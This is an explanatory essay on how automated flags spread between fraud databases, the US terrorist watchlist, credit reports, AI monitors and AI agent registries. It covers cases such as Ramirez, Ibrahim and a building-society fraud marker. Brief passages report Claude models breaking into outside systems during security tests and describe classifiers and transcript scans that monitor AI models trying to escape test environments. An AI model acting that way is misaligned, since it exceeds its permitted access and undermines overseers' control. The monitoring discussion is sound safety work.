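# How automated flags spread between monitoring systems, and how they are corrected, contested and retired

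## What a shared flag is and how it travels

An automated flag is a stored label that marks someone or something as suspect, risky or barred. Banks put flags on accounts, governments on travellers, online platforms on users, and AI developers on the outputs of their own models. Many of these organisations share their flags with one another because a person who has defrauded one lender can go straight to the next, though sharing flags also spreads mistakes. Cifas, a non-profit that runs the UK's largest shared database of fraud risks, estimates that its members use the database to prevent over a billion pounds of losses a year.

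Helen Marsh, an invented customer, sells her car for £4,000. The buyer pays by bank transfer with stolen money. A program at Marsh's bank matches the payment to a theft report and marks her account as one that receives stolen money for fraudsters. The bank closes the account and files the mark in a database that other firms can search. A phone company searches it that week and turns down her application for a contract. A second bank downloads the whole database every night, so it now has the mark too. An insurer's pricing model finds the mark and puts Marsh in its own "high risk" group, and the insurer sells its risk groups to a firm that screens tenants. Four months later the first bank sees the sale papers for the car, accepts that Marsh did nothing wrong and deletes its mark. The following year a landlord refuses her a flat. The landlord has never heard of the first bank, and the screening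 firm knows only that Marsh is high risk.

Marsh and her account are the *subject*: the person, account, output or AI agent that a flag is about. The first bank is the *originator*, the organisation or system that first raised the flag. The phone company, the second bank and the insurer are *recipients*, which receive a flag and act on it or store it. The insurer's "high risk" mark is a *derived flag*, a new flag that a recipient raises because of an earlier one. The landlord lacks the flag's *provenance*: the record of who raised it, when, on what evidence, and through whom it passed. That record would let anyone trace the refusal back to a car sale, rather than mistake the marks at two banks and an insurer for three separate warnings.

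The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5142306*, a late-2024 decision by the UK body that settles disputes between customers and financial firms, describes a similar real case. A first-time buyer called Mr R applied to Principality Building Society for a mortgage and was asked for six months of bank statements to prove his income. He filtered his online banking to show only his salary payments and printed the page. Each line gave the balance immediately after the payment. Principality compared those figures with the balances at the end of each day, found that they differed, and reported him to Cifas for "altered documents". It did not tell him, and he found out when his bank gave him notice that it would close his current account. The bank later confirmed that it had acted because of the marker (the British industry's word for such a flag) and would have kept the account open had it known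 the facts. It took Mr R two years to get the marker removed.

### What a flag record needs

A usable flag record has at least seven fields, and the absence of any one of them causes its own kind of trouble.

| Field | In Marsh's case | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Subject identifier | Name, date of birth, address, account number | The flag lands on another Helen Marsh, or misses this one when she moves house |
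| Reason | Received stolen money | Recipients cannot tell a suspected fraudster from a victim of fraud |
| Evidence | The payment and the theft report | Nobody can check the flag, so nobody can show that it is wrong |
| Author | The first bank | Marsh does not know whom to complain to |
| Date | The day the bank raised it | An old suspicion looks like a new one |
| Expiry | The day it lapses | The flag stays until somebody thinks to delete it |
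| Permitted uses | Fraud checks on applications | A fraud flag ends up deciding a tenancy |

The reason field matters because fraud-prevention agencies hold files on victims as well as suspects, as the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Fraud markers* explains. Cifas' *National Fraud Database Principles* require members to keep the two clearly apart and to be able to retrieve the evidence behind any case they file. A challenge begins with the member named in the author field, since Cifas' undated leaflet *Information for Consumers* directs anyone who disputes a record to that member first. Cifas can hold a risk record for up to six years before it expires, but the one in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5272383* lasts three because the customer was under 21 when Virgin Money filed it. She too learned of her marker indirectly, after she had trouble opening accounts elsewhere, though in her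 case the ombudsman found the marker justified.

Computer security teams exchange flags on internet addresses and malicious software in a machine-readable format called STIX 2.1, which the industry consortium OASIS made a standard in 2021. A sample record from OASIS flags one internet address and includes an author, a creation time, a time from which the flag is valid, and a link to a marking. OASIS's *STIX 2.1 Examples* describes such markings as guidance or permissions on how others may use the record. The record's description says only "Detected malicious activity from this address". A recipient can act on this description or ignore it, but cannot check it. Empty fields also matter, because software has to handle them in some way. In the products of Sumo Logic, a security analytics company, a flag with no end date never expires.

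Sometimes there is no record at all. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. On the platforms where outside contractors gave feedback on its models, a setting meant for internal use had switched off both logging and blocking. Flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms", so finding it later meant going back to the raw transcripts.

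### Copying, looking up and deriving

A flag can reach another system in three ways, and they differ mainly in what happens once the originator changes its mind.

The second bank in Marsh's story *copied* the flag. A copy is fast and works when the originator's system is down, but it misses any changes made since the last download. The US terrorist watchlist relies heavily on this method. It is the government's consolidated dataset of known or reasonably suspected terrorists, and media reports put it at some 2 million identities at the end of 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorist Watchlist* (2024). The Terrorist Screening Center, which the FBI administers, exports subsets of the list to other agencies. These subsets include the No Fly List, used to screen airline passengers, and a file in the FBI's crime information system that local police use. Information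 those agencies gather when they encounter a listed person may be added to the list. GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, describes harm to travellers who resemble a listed person and to others who stay listed after the grounds for listing them have gone.

The phone company *looked up* the flag when it needed an answer. Credit files mostly work this way. A credit reference agency collects lenders' reports on who has borrowed and who has repaid, and other lenders check a person's file when that person applies for a loan. One lender's wrong report of a missed payment can therefore make credit more expensive everywhere else. (Cifas members also search its database when they receive an application, but Cifas is not a credit reference agency and its records are not for judging creditworthiness.) A correction at the source reaches every later lookup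 but doesn't change decisions that recipients have already made. Which?'s *Locked out* found that banks very rarely reopen a closed account, even when the customer wins a complaint about it.

The insurer *derived* a flag. Derived flags are the hardest to trace because each has a new author, a new date and often a new reason, and they remain when the original is deleted. A lender can produce them unintentionally. LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *How automated fraud decisioning helps car finance companies*, a vendor's account, describes a lender, Advantage Finance, that automatically refuses applications based on Cifas matches and also automatically files new fraud cases to Cifas. Cifas requires clear, relevant and rigorous evidence for each filing, which should rule out a case based only on an earlier match. If Cifas did accept such a case, its database would hold two records of the same suspicion.

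AI monitors routinely raise derived flags. A monitor is an AI model or program that checks another AI system's behaviour or outputs, and developers often run several in sequence. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, point out that one AI judge's score can persist as a tag on a revised text, or as a label that the next stage reads. The score may then influence the second judge's verdict, without any record of how much.

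### Evidence or verdict

A recipient can treat a flag as *evidence*, which is a reason to look further, or as a *verdict*, which it acts on directly. The originator may have no control over which the recipient chooses.

Lantern, a programme through which technology companies exchange warnings about child sexual exploitation, treats a shared flag as evidence. Under the rules in the Tech Coalition's *Advancing child safety through signal sharing*, each company that receives a signal must investigate on its own platform before it acts, and Lantern does not support automated enforcement. Participants, including OpenAI, shared 2,047,982 signals from 2023 to 2025, and the programme counts 353,806 enforcement actions against accounts, web addresses and pieces of content. That is about one action for every six signals, but the ratio does not measure accuracy, because several companies may act on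 one signal and many signals will concern accounts that do not exist on a given recipient's platform.

Cifas's position on automatic refusals is less clear. Its consumer leaflet says that members must not reject an application just because of a match and must investigate further. Yet in a guest post published by Cifas (2018), an analyst at a software vendor welcomed a rule change that let members decline applicants automatically, and asked how a firm could show that a manual check would have produced the same result. Cifas's current notice to applicants recognises that a member's software might decide by itself that someone poses a fraud risk. Cifas has a clearer rule for a separate service that circulates confidential intelligence reports. Members may investigate because of a report but may not give it as the reason for a refusal.

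Rules of this kind work only as far as recipients follow them. In Mr R's case, Principality argued that a marker does not automatically lead to refusal and that other firms are responsible for their own decisions. The ombudsman replied that in practice most lenders refuse when they see one. He held Principality responsible for the closed account and awarded Mr R £1,000, but found that the other bank had been entitled to rely on the entry. Principality called that inconsistent. The two findings are consistent if a shared database is supposed to spare each member from repeating the investigation, but then an entry's accuracy depends almost entirely on how carefully the first firm investigates.

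Within an automated system, the same score can serve as evidence and trigger a flag directly. Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Makes the Decision?*, audited a pipeline that looks for illicit Bitcoin transactions. An AI investigator gathers evidence, including risk scores for the wallets involved, and an AI judge reaches a verdict and writes a justification that cites regulations. A fixed rule also reads the wallet scores and can flag a case without the judge. The researchers switched the components on and off in every combination and attributed about 94% of the credit for flags to the fixed rule. An analyst reading the justification would think the AI had weighed the evidence to reach the decision, when in most cases the score had determined it.

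Acting on a flag immediately can still be the right design. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that looks for AI models trying to break out of a test environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. A wrong flag interrupts one test, whereas a slow response could let a model reach outside systems. Human review can also fail. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags on faulty training environments as false alarms, which kept those environments in use longer. In Marsh's case, by contrast, a few days' delay would have done the phone company little harm, and she had no quick way to undo its refusal.

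### Why most flags can be wrong

A *false positive* is a flag on a subject that does not deserve it. The share of flags that are false positives depends on both the detector and the *base rate*, the share of all subjects that deserve a flag.

Suppose a bank has 100,000 customers and 1 in 1,000 is a fraudster, which makes 100. Its detector catches 90% of fraudsters, so it flags 90 of them. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,900 customers, which adds 999. Of the 1,089 customers with a flag, 90 deserve it:

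90 / (90 + 999) ≈ 8%

About eleven of every twelve flags are wrong, even though the detector rarely flags any given honest customer, because honest customers far outnumber fraudsters. If 1 customer in 100 were a fraudster, about 48% of the same detector's flags would be correct. With fraudsters still at 1 in 1,000, cutting the share of honest customers it flags from 1% to 0.1% would raise the share of correct flags to 47%. A firm that receives only the flag doesn't know any of these numbers. If all 1,089 flags are passed to a hundred other firms, the share of correct ones stays at 8%, and a hundred more firms may turn away each of the 999 honest customers who were flagged.

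In real searches, a far smaller share of flags can point to serious cases. After Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity. A first stage looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, roughly 2%. Claude then reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as severe. The first stage was deliberately broad, so nearly all of its flags concerned something other than a serious break-in. That was harmless as long as a flag only sent a transcript for further review.

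Whoever runs a system of shared flags is responsible for seven tasks, almost any of which could have prevented the landlord from refusing Marsh. The originator has to *record* the flag with its grounds and *pass it on* only to those with a proper use for it. Recipients have to *weigh* it without counting the same suspicion more than once. The flag has to *expire*. If it proves wrong, somebody has to *correct* every copy and everything derived from it, and the subject needs a way to *contest* it. Somebody also has to *measure* how many flags are wrong and how long they last, to check whether the other six tasks are being done.

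## Recording a flag and matching it to the right subject

An originator that records a flag has to decide whether its suspicion is strong enough to store, and has to describe the subject clearly enough that someone at another organisation can recognise them. Helen Marsh's bank described her well enough that its flag followed the right person everywhere, but she had done nothing wrong. Other people are wrongly matched to a sound flag that belongs to somebody else with the same name.

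### How a person enters the US terrorist watchlist

Intelligence and federal law enforcement agencies nominate people for the watchlist, and the Threat Screening Center (called the Terrorist Screening Center until the FBI renamed it in March 2025) accepts or rejects each nomination. GAO describes two routes. When the suspicion concerns international terrorism, the National Counterterrorism Center keeps the person's details and the case against them in a classified database called TIDE, and shares them with the Screening Center for review. Only the FBI can nominate people suspected of purely domestic terrorism. If an FBI investigation later finds no link to terrorism, the FBI is supposed to close it and ask for the person's removal. The FBI also administers the Screening Center, so in domestic cases it both makes the nomination and runs the body that decides on it.

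The watchlist is sensitive but unclassified, and consists of identifying information: names, birth dates, fingerprints, photographs and iris scans. Keeping the classified evidence in a separate database lets airport staff and police officers use the list without access to secrets, but it also means they can't tell when the evidence is weak.

The usual test for a nomination is *reasonable suspicion*. The government must know or reasonably suspect that the person has engaged, is engaging or intends to engage in terrorism, which includes preparing or aiding it. In US police law, the same phrase describes what an officer needs for a brief stop, which is less than the "probable cause" needed for an arrest. A nomination must also include enough identifying information for a screener to tell whether a traveller is the person on the list. The amount required varies by subset of the list, and the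 government keeps the details secret.

An accepted entry goes into one of five subsets, which have very different consequences. GAO describes the subsets for "US persons", meaning citizens, nationals and lawful permanent residents.

| Subset | Who belongs in it | What can happen to a US person in it |
|---|---|---|
| No Fly List | People who meet the standard and also pose a threat of terrorism against an aircraft, the US homeland or a US government facility abroad, or of violent terrorism that they are able to carry out | They cannot board any flight to, from or over the United States |
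| Selectee List | People who meet the standard and further criteria that the government keeps secret | They go through enhanced airport screening, and an air marshal may join their flight |
| Expanded Selectee List | People who meet the standard but not the Selectee List's further criteria | The same as for the Selectee List |
| Other Known or Suspected Terrorists | People who meet the standard but do not qualify for the No Fly or Selectee Lists; this is the default subset | The government may refuse permanent residents citizenship or entry |
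| Watchlist Exceptions | People who do not meet the standard but have a connection to a known or suspected terrorist | Citizens may lose benefits such as faster airport screening; permanent residents may face extra immigration checks |

The last row is odd because the government can include people in its terrorist dataset without reasonably suspecting them of terrorism, based on their ties to someone it does suspect. The consequences for these people are real, though milder than a flying ban, and they have little chance of learning the cause.

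The government's general policy is neither to confirm nor to deny that somebody is on the watchlist, on the grounds that a suspect who knew could change their behaviour or destroy evidence. Local police who stop a driver and find a match have instructions to approach with caution, contact the Screening Center and not tell the driver. Fairly few Americans are on the list. Just Security's *Oversight Board’s Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul* puts the number at about 6,000, citing the latest count by the government's own privacy board. Many more can be wrongly matched to the list because they resemble someone on it.

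### Wrong entries and wrong matches

Two different errors can cause a traveler the same trouble at an airport. In a *wrong entry*, the list includes someone who does not belong on it. In a *wrong match*, the entry is correct, but the screener or the software applies it to someone else.

An entry may be wrong because the information behind the nomination was false or because someone made a clerical error. Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student, was put on the No Fly List because an FBI agent filled in a form incorrectly. An entry that was right when the agency made it can also become wrong when circumstances change, such as when the person cuts ties with a suspect. GAO also describes cases in which an official mistakenly adds an innocent traveller's details to a real suspect's record. Every later check of that traveller will then closely match the record. Adding more identifiers makes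 this error worse, because the extra details are the innocent person's own.

Wrong entries and wrong matches also need different repairs. Removing or amending a wrong entry fixes the source. After a wrong match, the listed person should stay listed, so the agency that made the mistake has to keep a separate record about the innocent person. Customs and Border Protection, which checks people at the border, creates an "override" record so that its officers do not pull the same traveller aside again. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport screening, adds misidentified travellers to a Cleared List. Travellers on this list should avoid further trouble if they give the right reference number with each booking.

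A designer therefore needs to know whether people are wrongly flagged more often because they share a terrorist's name or because an agency nominated them when it shouldn't have. The first error calls for better matching and the second for stricter evidence rules, and neither remedy corrects the other error.

### What a birth date adds

Matching software usually removes accents and hyphens from names and converts them to lowercase before comparing them. A strict program accepts only identical names, so it misses a person recorded as Mohammed in one system and Muhammad in another. A looser program scores how similar two names are and reports every pair above a threshold. This catches more alternative spellings but also produces more matches to the wrong person.

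The number of strangers a system will stop is roughly a product of three numbers:

people screened × chance that a stranger's name matches × chance that the other details match too

Suppose a company screens a million applicants, ten of whom are on a list. One applicant in 1,000 shares, by coincidence, a first and last name with someone listed, so about 1,000 unlisted people match by name. If birth dates are spread evenly over 50 years, there are about 18,250 possible dates, so each of these people has a 1 in 18,250 chance of also matching the listed person's birth date. But the list contains errors: it gives the correct birth date for eight of the ten, a date a few months off for one, and a badly wrong date for the last. Four of the eight with correct dates have also moved since the originator recorded their address.

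| What must match | Listed people found (of 10) | Strangers stopped | Share of matches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Name, and birth date within a year either way | 9 | 40 | 18% |
| Name and exact birth date | 8 | 0.05 | 99% |
| Name, exact birth date and current address | 4 | almost none | almost 100% |

Adding an approximate birth date to the name removes 96% of the false matches and loses one real match. Requiring the exact date removes nearly all the remaining false matches but loses one more real one. Requiring a matching address as well isn't worthwhile here, because few false matches remain and people who have moved would be missed. The address is more useful in doubtful cases, where a matching one can confirm the identification but a different one shouldn't rule anybody out.

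This calculation slightly overstates how well a birth date distinguishes people with the same name. Names go in and out of fashion, so two people called Kevin are more likely than chance to be close in age, and officials often write 1 January for people who don't know their birthday. Even at the same error rate, a system that screened two million people a day would stop the wrong person because their name and birth date matched a flag about once every nine days.

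### The terrorist alerts on credit reports

TransUnion, one of the three big US credit reporting agencies, sold a service that worked like the first row of that table. The U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) sets out the facts. The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals with whom it is generally unlawful to do business. From 2002, TransUnion offered businesses an add-on to its credit check that compared the customer's name with the OFAC list. If the first and last names matched, TransUnion put an alert on the credit report. During the events in the case, the software compared only names, although a credit file normally includes a birth date and past addresses.

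In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez and his wife went to buy a car at a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California. After they agreed a price, the dealer ran a credit check, and Ramirez's report carried the words "INPUT NAME MATCHES NAME ON THE OFAC DATABASE". This was literally true of his name, but the salesman told him that Nissan would not sell him the car because he was on a "terrorist list". His wife bought it in her own name.

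The salesman had a legal reason to interpret the alert as he did. A dealer may break the law by selling to a listed person but loses only a sale by turning away an innocent customer, so a cautious business will treat even a weak match as conclusive. Ramirez asked TransUnion for his file the next day. The copy it sent him did not mention the alert, which he learned about from a separate letter. He consulted a lawyer and cancelled a trip to Mexico. TransUnion eventually removed the alert.

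Ramirez sued on behalf of everyone to whom TransUnion had sent a similar letter between 1 January and 26 July 2011, a class of 8,185 people. TransUnion had given potential creditors reports with the alert about 1,853 of them (23%). The other 6,332 had the alert in their files, but no business received it in that period. These figures don't show the service's total number of false matches, because the class excludes anyone who never received such a letter.

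A jury awarded damages to the whole class, and an appeals court approved a total of about $40 million. The Supreme Court reversed that decision by five votes to four. It held that the 1,853 could sue over the inaccuracy, because sending a third party a report that labels someone a potential terrorist resembles defamation. The 6,332 could not sue, because federal courts don't recognise an inaccurate record as a harm when nobody outside the company sees it. This second group argued that TransUnion might send the alert out later. The majority accepted that a sufficiently imminent risk of harm can justify a court order to prevent it, but found that the risk in this case could not justify damages.

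The ruling treats the injury as occurring when an alert is shared. That is a reasonable rule for compensation but a poor one for designing a flagging system, because by the time a creditor receives the alert, the customer is already trying to make a purchase. The same defective matching produced all 8,185 alerts, and the 6,332 people escaped harm in those months only because no potential creditor received their reports.

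### The wrong John Phillips

A birth date would probably have spared Ramirez, but John Phillips, an American from Cartersville, Georgia, was mistaken for an Englishman with the same name and birthday. WSB-TV's *US citizen detained by ICE at Atlanta Airport as he boarded flight* (2026) reports his account. Phillips was about to fly to Las Vegas for work when an airline agent told him that Delta was trying to upgrade his seat and that he should board last. He says three agents from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) then pinned him to the wall in the passage to the aircraft and handcuffed him. After about five minutes they found his Georgia ID and showed him a photograph of the Englishman, who Phillips said looked nothing like him except that both were white.

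ICE had confirmed the incident but not fully explained it when the story appeared on 10 August 2026, so it is not public which database produced the match. The match may have had nothing to do with the terrorist watchlist. Phillips was baffled that the ID check and facial recognition he had already passed at security had not cleared him. Those checks confirm that a traveller is the person on his own ID card, but distinguishing him from the person an agency is looking for requires somebody to compare him with that person's record.

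The agents had such a record with them. Checking the photograph before handcuffing Phillips would have taken a few seconds, and he was waiting to board a plane and had nowhere to go. An immigration lawyer, Charles Kuck, told WSB-TV that a matching name and birth date do not amount to probable cause for an arrest. Whether or not a court would agree, the agents should have checked the photograph first. A match on two details is a good reason to check a third, especially before taking drastic action.

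### Subjects that can change their identity

Ramirez and Phillips could at least prove who they were, because a person's face and birth date are hard to change. An AI agent's only identity is the name, account or number somebody has given it, and its operator can often get another one in minutes.

The largest natural experiment so far involves ERC-8004, a proposed standard for public registries of AI agents. The registries run on blockchains, shared ledgers that no single operator controls, and anyone can register an agent. An *identity registry* gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing its services. A *reputation registry* stores scores from the agent's clients, which other agents can use to decide whether to hire it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every registration and every piece of feedback on three blockchains from the launch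 in early 2026 to 13 May. The standard also provides for independent checks of agents' work, but nobody had put that part into service on those blockchains.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid description file | 29.3% | 83.3% | 26.9% |
| Agents with a valid file and a live service address | 3% | 4% | 15% |
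| Reviewers who appear to be coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left once those reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of manipulating a score | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most of the registered identities are placeholders. On BNB Smart Chain, five in six agents have a properly written file, but only one in 25 has a valid file with a service that responds. A recipient who checked that a record was complete would therefore learn very little about whether there is an agent behind it. On Ethereum, the top 1% of wallets (accounts that hold blockchain assets) own 58.5% of the agents, and 446 bulk transactions created nearly half of all agents there.

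The feedback has worse problems. The standard forbids owners from rating their own agents, but the software enforces this by comparing account addresses, so an owner can get around it by opening another account. Clients choose what to rate, such as speed or success rate, and which scale to use, so two agents' scores may not be comparable. On each of the three blockchains, over 98% of the feedback includes neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task, according to a summary of the findings by Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*. Such feedback is like a flag record with an empty evidence field.

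The figures for fake reviewers come from tracing which account first sent money to each reviewer's account and grouping reviewers that share a funder. A shared funder suggests a common controller but does not prove it, since a business might fund accounts for many genuine customers, and Zhang and colleagues call the groups "candidate" campaigns. The figures for the cost of manipulation don't depend on this method. Submitting one top score cost between a quarter of a cent and six cents, and one was enough to lift the median rated agent above 90, the researchers' threshold for trust.

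Xiong and colleagues find that destroying a reputation is as easy as inventing one. For flags, false bad marks matter more than false praise. Because identities are easy to replace, an operator who deserves a bad mark can abandon the identity and register again, while an honest operator who has spent months building a record has to stay and live with a false mark. Agents in these registries can also change owners, because each identity is a token that its holder can transfer. The history stays with the token, so even with the correct identifier, a recipient may match the record to the wrong operator, and hold a new owner responsible for what the last one did or trust a swindler who has bought a good name.

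Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, work out when the fear of losing a reputation is enough to keep such an agent honest. In their model an agent's reputation has a level, meaning how good its ratings are, and a maturity, meaning how long a record supports them. Both bring in business. At any moment the agent can go on working honestly or cheat once, take some of the money that clients have entrusted to it, and start again from a worse position. Leaving out the dynamics, cheating pays when

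G > (V − V₀) + c + S

where G is the gain from cheating, V is the future value of the present identity, V₀ is the value of the position after starting again, c is the direct cost of recovering, and S is any deposit that the agent forfeits.

Suppose an agent could steal $2,000 and its established identity is worth $5,000 in future business. If it can rebuild its ratings within days, a new identity might be worth $4,500. Cheating then costs it $500 plus a few cents for registration, so it cheats. If rebuilding takes a year and a new identity is worth only $1,000, cheating costs $4,000 and the agent does better by staying honest. A forfeitable deposit of $1,600 would also keep an agent that can rebuild quickly honest, though Gatta and colleagues note that larger deposits make honest work more expensive too. A good reputation also attracts more money to steal, so the gain from cheating rises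 with the value of the identity, and a spotless record alone is not a reason to entrust an agent with any sum.

The result is theoretical, and the model omits things that real operators may care about, such as the law. But it shows what a registry can change. The registry can make identities more expensive, tie them to a person or company that courts can reach, require deposits, or make newcomers wait before they handle much money. The waiting period also burdens honest newcomers.

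Zhang and colleagues instead limit the damage that fake identities can do, however many there are. In their design, each agent states how much it is willing to risk on each of the others it trusts, and a payment goes through only along a chain of these commitments with enough left to cover it. If honest agents have extended a total of $20 of trust to a swindler, they cannot have more than $20 at risk, even if the swindler creates ten thousand identities that vouch for one another. In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, the amount at risk stayed within the limit, and approving a common payment cost about 4 to 21 cents.

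The design also limits the damage from false accusations. A complaint after a payment permanently uses up the trust along the chain, so a malicious buyer could ruin honest sellers' connections by complaining about good work. But the buyer must first pay honest agents, and if chains can have at most four links, each dollar paid to them can destroy no more than three dollars of trust. The scheme depends on someone choosing a starting set of agents that everyone assumes to be honest.

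### What to require before storing a flag

The standard of evidence should depend on the worst thing a recipient may do with the flag. The watchlist partly follows this principle, since a flying ban requires a specific threat as well as reasonable suspicion. Cifas's strict evidence rule also fits, because many lenders treat a marker as conclusive. A low standard is defensible when a flag leads only to a second look by someone who can see the evidence, but not once it reaches recipients who see only the name and the label. An originator who cannot control what recipients do should assume the harsher use.

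A flag on a person should include at least a full name, a full birth date and one further detail that the recipient can check on the spot, such as a photograph or a document number. A flag without a birth date may still help an investigator, but software shouldn't refuse anyone because of it. The record should also state which details matched. "Same name, birth date not compared" would have taken up no more room on Ramirez's credit report than the alert did, and the salesman would have known what to ask about. An AI agent's registry number is too easy to replace to be its only identifier. A useful flag would also name the operator, or an account with a deposit that the operator would not want to lose, and would record any change of owner.

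The hardest of these decisions is whether to store weak entries at all. Investigators have a fair argument for keeping them, since a loose connection that means nothing today may fit with something that arrives next month. The Supreme Court's majority would add that an unshared record has not yet hurt anyone in a way that calls for damages. Both arguments are weaker because stored entries tend to be shared with new users. The government exports the Watchlist Exceptions to the Departments of Homeland Security and State for immigration and visa checks, and to TSA for deciding who gets faster airport screening. Other agencies can obtain them with approval. An originator that wants to keep weak entries can avoid most of this sharing by holding them in its own investigative files, with a separate label and an early expiry date, and by leaving them out of every export until new evidence brings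 them up to the ordinary standard.

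## Passing a flag to other systems

The Threat Screening Center sends watchlist entries to other agencies, which decide under their own rules who may board a plane or receive a visa. These agencies often keep the entries in their own databases. A form that an FBI agent completes in California can therefore affect a visa interview in Kuala Lumpur, where nobody has met the agent or seen the evidence.

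### Where watchlist entries go

According to GAO, TSA receives the No Fly, Selectee and Expanded Selectee Lists, while every screening agency that takes part in the watchlist receives the default subset of other suspects. An entry can therefore reach many agencies even when the case behind it is too weak to ban the person from flying.

Agencies consult the watchlist for many decisions that have little to do with flying, including applications for passports, visas, immigration benefits, security clearances and transport workers' credentials, and background checks for firearms and explosives. A match is usually supposed to inform the decision rather than settle it, though the No Fly List is the main exception.

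Rahinah Ibrahim's lawsuit over the form that put her on the No Fly List produced an unusually detailed public description of the systems that receive flags. The Ninth Circuit's *Ibrahim v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2019), a ruling on her lawyers' fees, lists these systems as described in evidence at her 2013 trial.

| System | Who uses it | What happens after a match |
|---|---|---|
| No Fly List | TSA and airlines | The airline refuses to board the passenger |
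| Selectee List | TSA and airlines | The passenger goes through extra screening |
| Known and Suspected Terrorist File | Police, through the FBI's crime information system | The officer sees an alert with advice to phone the Screening Center |
| CLASS | State Department staff who decide on visas and passports | The visa officer can ask for a security review, which includes classified intelligence |
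| TECS and IBIS | The Department of Homeland Security, including border officers | Officers refer a possible match to the Screening Center |
| TUSCAN | Canada | Unknown: the US government declined to explain |
| TACTICS | Australia | Unknown, for the same reason |

These systems also pass entries to one another. CLASS takes entries from the watchlist, TECS and the State Department's own staff, so a single suspicion can reach a visa officer by several routes and look like several suspicions. The visa officer can ask someone to look at the intelligence, but an airline's check-in agent has only the name on the list and must act on it.

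### When a police officer gets an alert

A police officer who stops a driver for speeding will usually run the driver's details through the FBI's crime information system. If the details resemble a watchlist entry, the officer's screen shows an alert and a phone number for the Screening Center, where an analyst can work out whether the driver is the person on the list. In a January 2026 report, GAO examined how well this works, based on 26 interviews with officials from 55 organisations, mostly police forces, sheriff's offices and regional intelligence centres.

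In 12 of the 26 interviews, officials said their officers did not always phone when they should. In 13, they did not believe all their officers were prepared to handle an alert. Some officers didn't know what the watchlist was for, and others were too busy or missed the instructions. Officials in six interviews said the alert could be hard to find among everything else on the screen.

The interviews covered only four states, so the proportions may not hold for the whole country. But GAO chose those states partly because their police had reported many encounters with people on the watchlist, and officers with less experience of such encounters are unlikely to be better prepared. All five rural forces in the sample were unaware of any outreach by the Screening Center. Alerts are rare for any one force, since state and local police accounted for about 5% of confirmed encounters in fiscal years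 2019 to 2024, and 2,198 agencies reported them.

The Center has written a one-page guide for officers and made a short training video, both available on an FBI website. In nearly half of the interviews where officials wanted more material, they said a one-page guide or a short video would be ideal, unaware that both already existed. Between 2019 and 2024 the Center held 43 outreach events, only four of them for individual police agencies.

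Phoning the Center is also voluntary. An officer who decides that the driver isn't the person on the list doesn't have to call. The Center prefers this because a call about every possible match would overload its phone lines. The arrangement is reasonable if officers judge matches well, but the Center has little way to tell whether they do. It once had a unit that compared a sample of alerts with the calls it received and contacted forces that had not phoned. The unit closed about five years before the report, partly for lack of resources.

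GAO warns that an officer who doesn't understand an alert may overreact, for example by making an improper arrest, or may overlook a real suspect. A phone check protects people only if someone calls before acting. An innocent driver is harmed most when an officer wrongly concludes that the driver is the suspect and doesn't phone, and the Center then has no record of the mistake.

### Ibrahim's nine years

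In November 2004 Kevin Kelley, an FBI agent in San Jose, nominated Ibrahim to the watchlist while she was studying for a doctorate at Stanford. The form he used sent a name to every appropriate database by default, and agents had to tick the ones that should *not* receive it. Kelley ticked the ones he wanted. He meant to put her on the Selectee List, CLASS and the lists for Canada and Australia, but he excluded her from all four and put her on the No Fly List and IBIS.

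On 2 January 2005 Ibrahim arrived at San Francisco airport with her 14-year-old daughter to fly to a conference in Hawaii. She was recovering from surgery and had asked for a wheelchair. Airline staff found her name on the No Fly List and called the police, who handcuffed her and held her in a cell for about two hours. On or around the same day, the Screening Center determined that she should not have been on the list and took her off it. She flew to Hawaii the next day with a boarding pass marked for extra screening.

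The Center had corrected the worst part of the mistake almost immediately, but she was still in the watchlist database. She was also on the Selectee List and in CLASS, although Kelley's form had excluded her from both. The trial judge didn't explain how this happened in the findings.

The day after the arrest, a State Department official wrote to a colleague about a stack of visas awaiting revocation, including Ibrahim's. The cases came from entries made by Kelley's part of the FBI's system and contained "virtually no derogatory information". The official had no time to phone each agent to find out why the FBI was investigating each person. The visa office decided to treat the opening of an investigation as sufficient indication that the person might be ineligible.

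The department revoked Ibrahim's visa on 31 January. A week later, an official told the embassy in Kuala Lumpur that the approach was to "revoke first and resolve the issues later", and guessed that she would probably qualify for a new visa. The department also put its own warning in CLASS for anyone handling a future application. This warning was a derived flag, because it followed from the revocation, which Kelley's nomination had led to.

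Ibrahim learned of this only in March, when airline staff in Kuala Lumpur refused to let her fly back to Stanford. One of them told her there was a note beside her name to call the police. She complained to TSA, which took almost a year to reply and didn't say whether she was on any list. Meanwhile, agencies kept adding her to lists and removing her from them.

| Date | Watchlist database | Other systems |
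|---|---|---|
| November 2004 | Added | Added to the No Fly List and IBIS |
| January 2005 | Still in it | Off the No Fly List; on the Selectee List and in CLASS |
| December 2005 | Still in it | Off the Selectee List; added to the lists for Canada and Australia around this time |
| September 2006 | Removed | Unclear whether other agencies removed her too |
| March 2007 | Added again | Unclear which agencies the Center notified |
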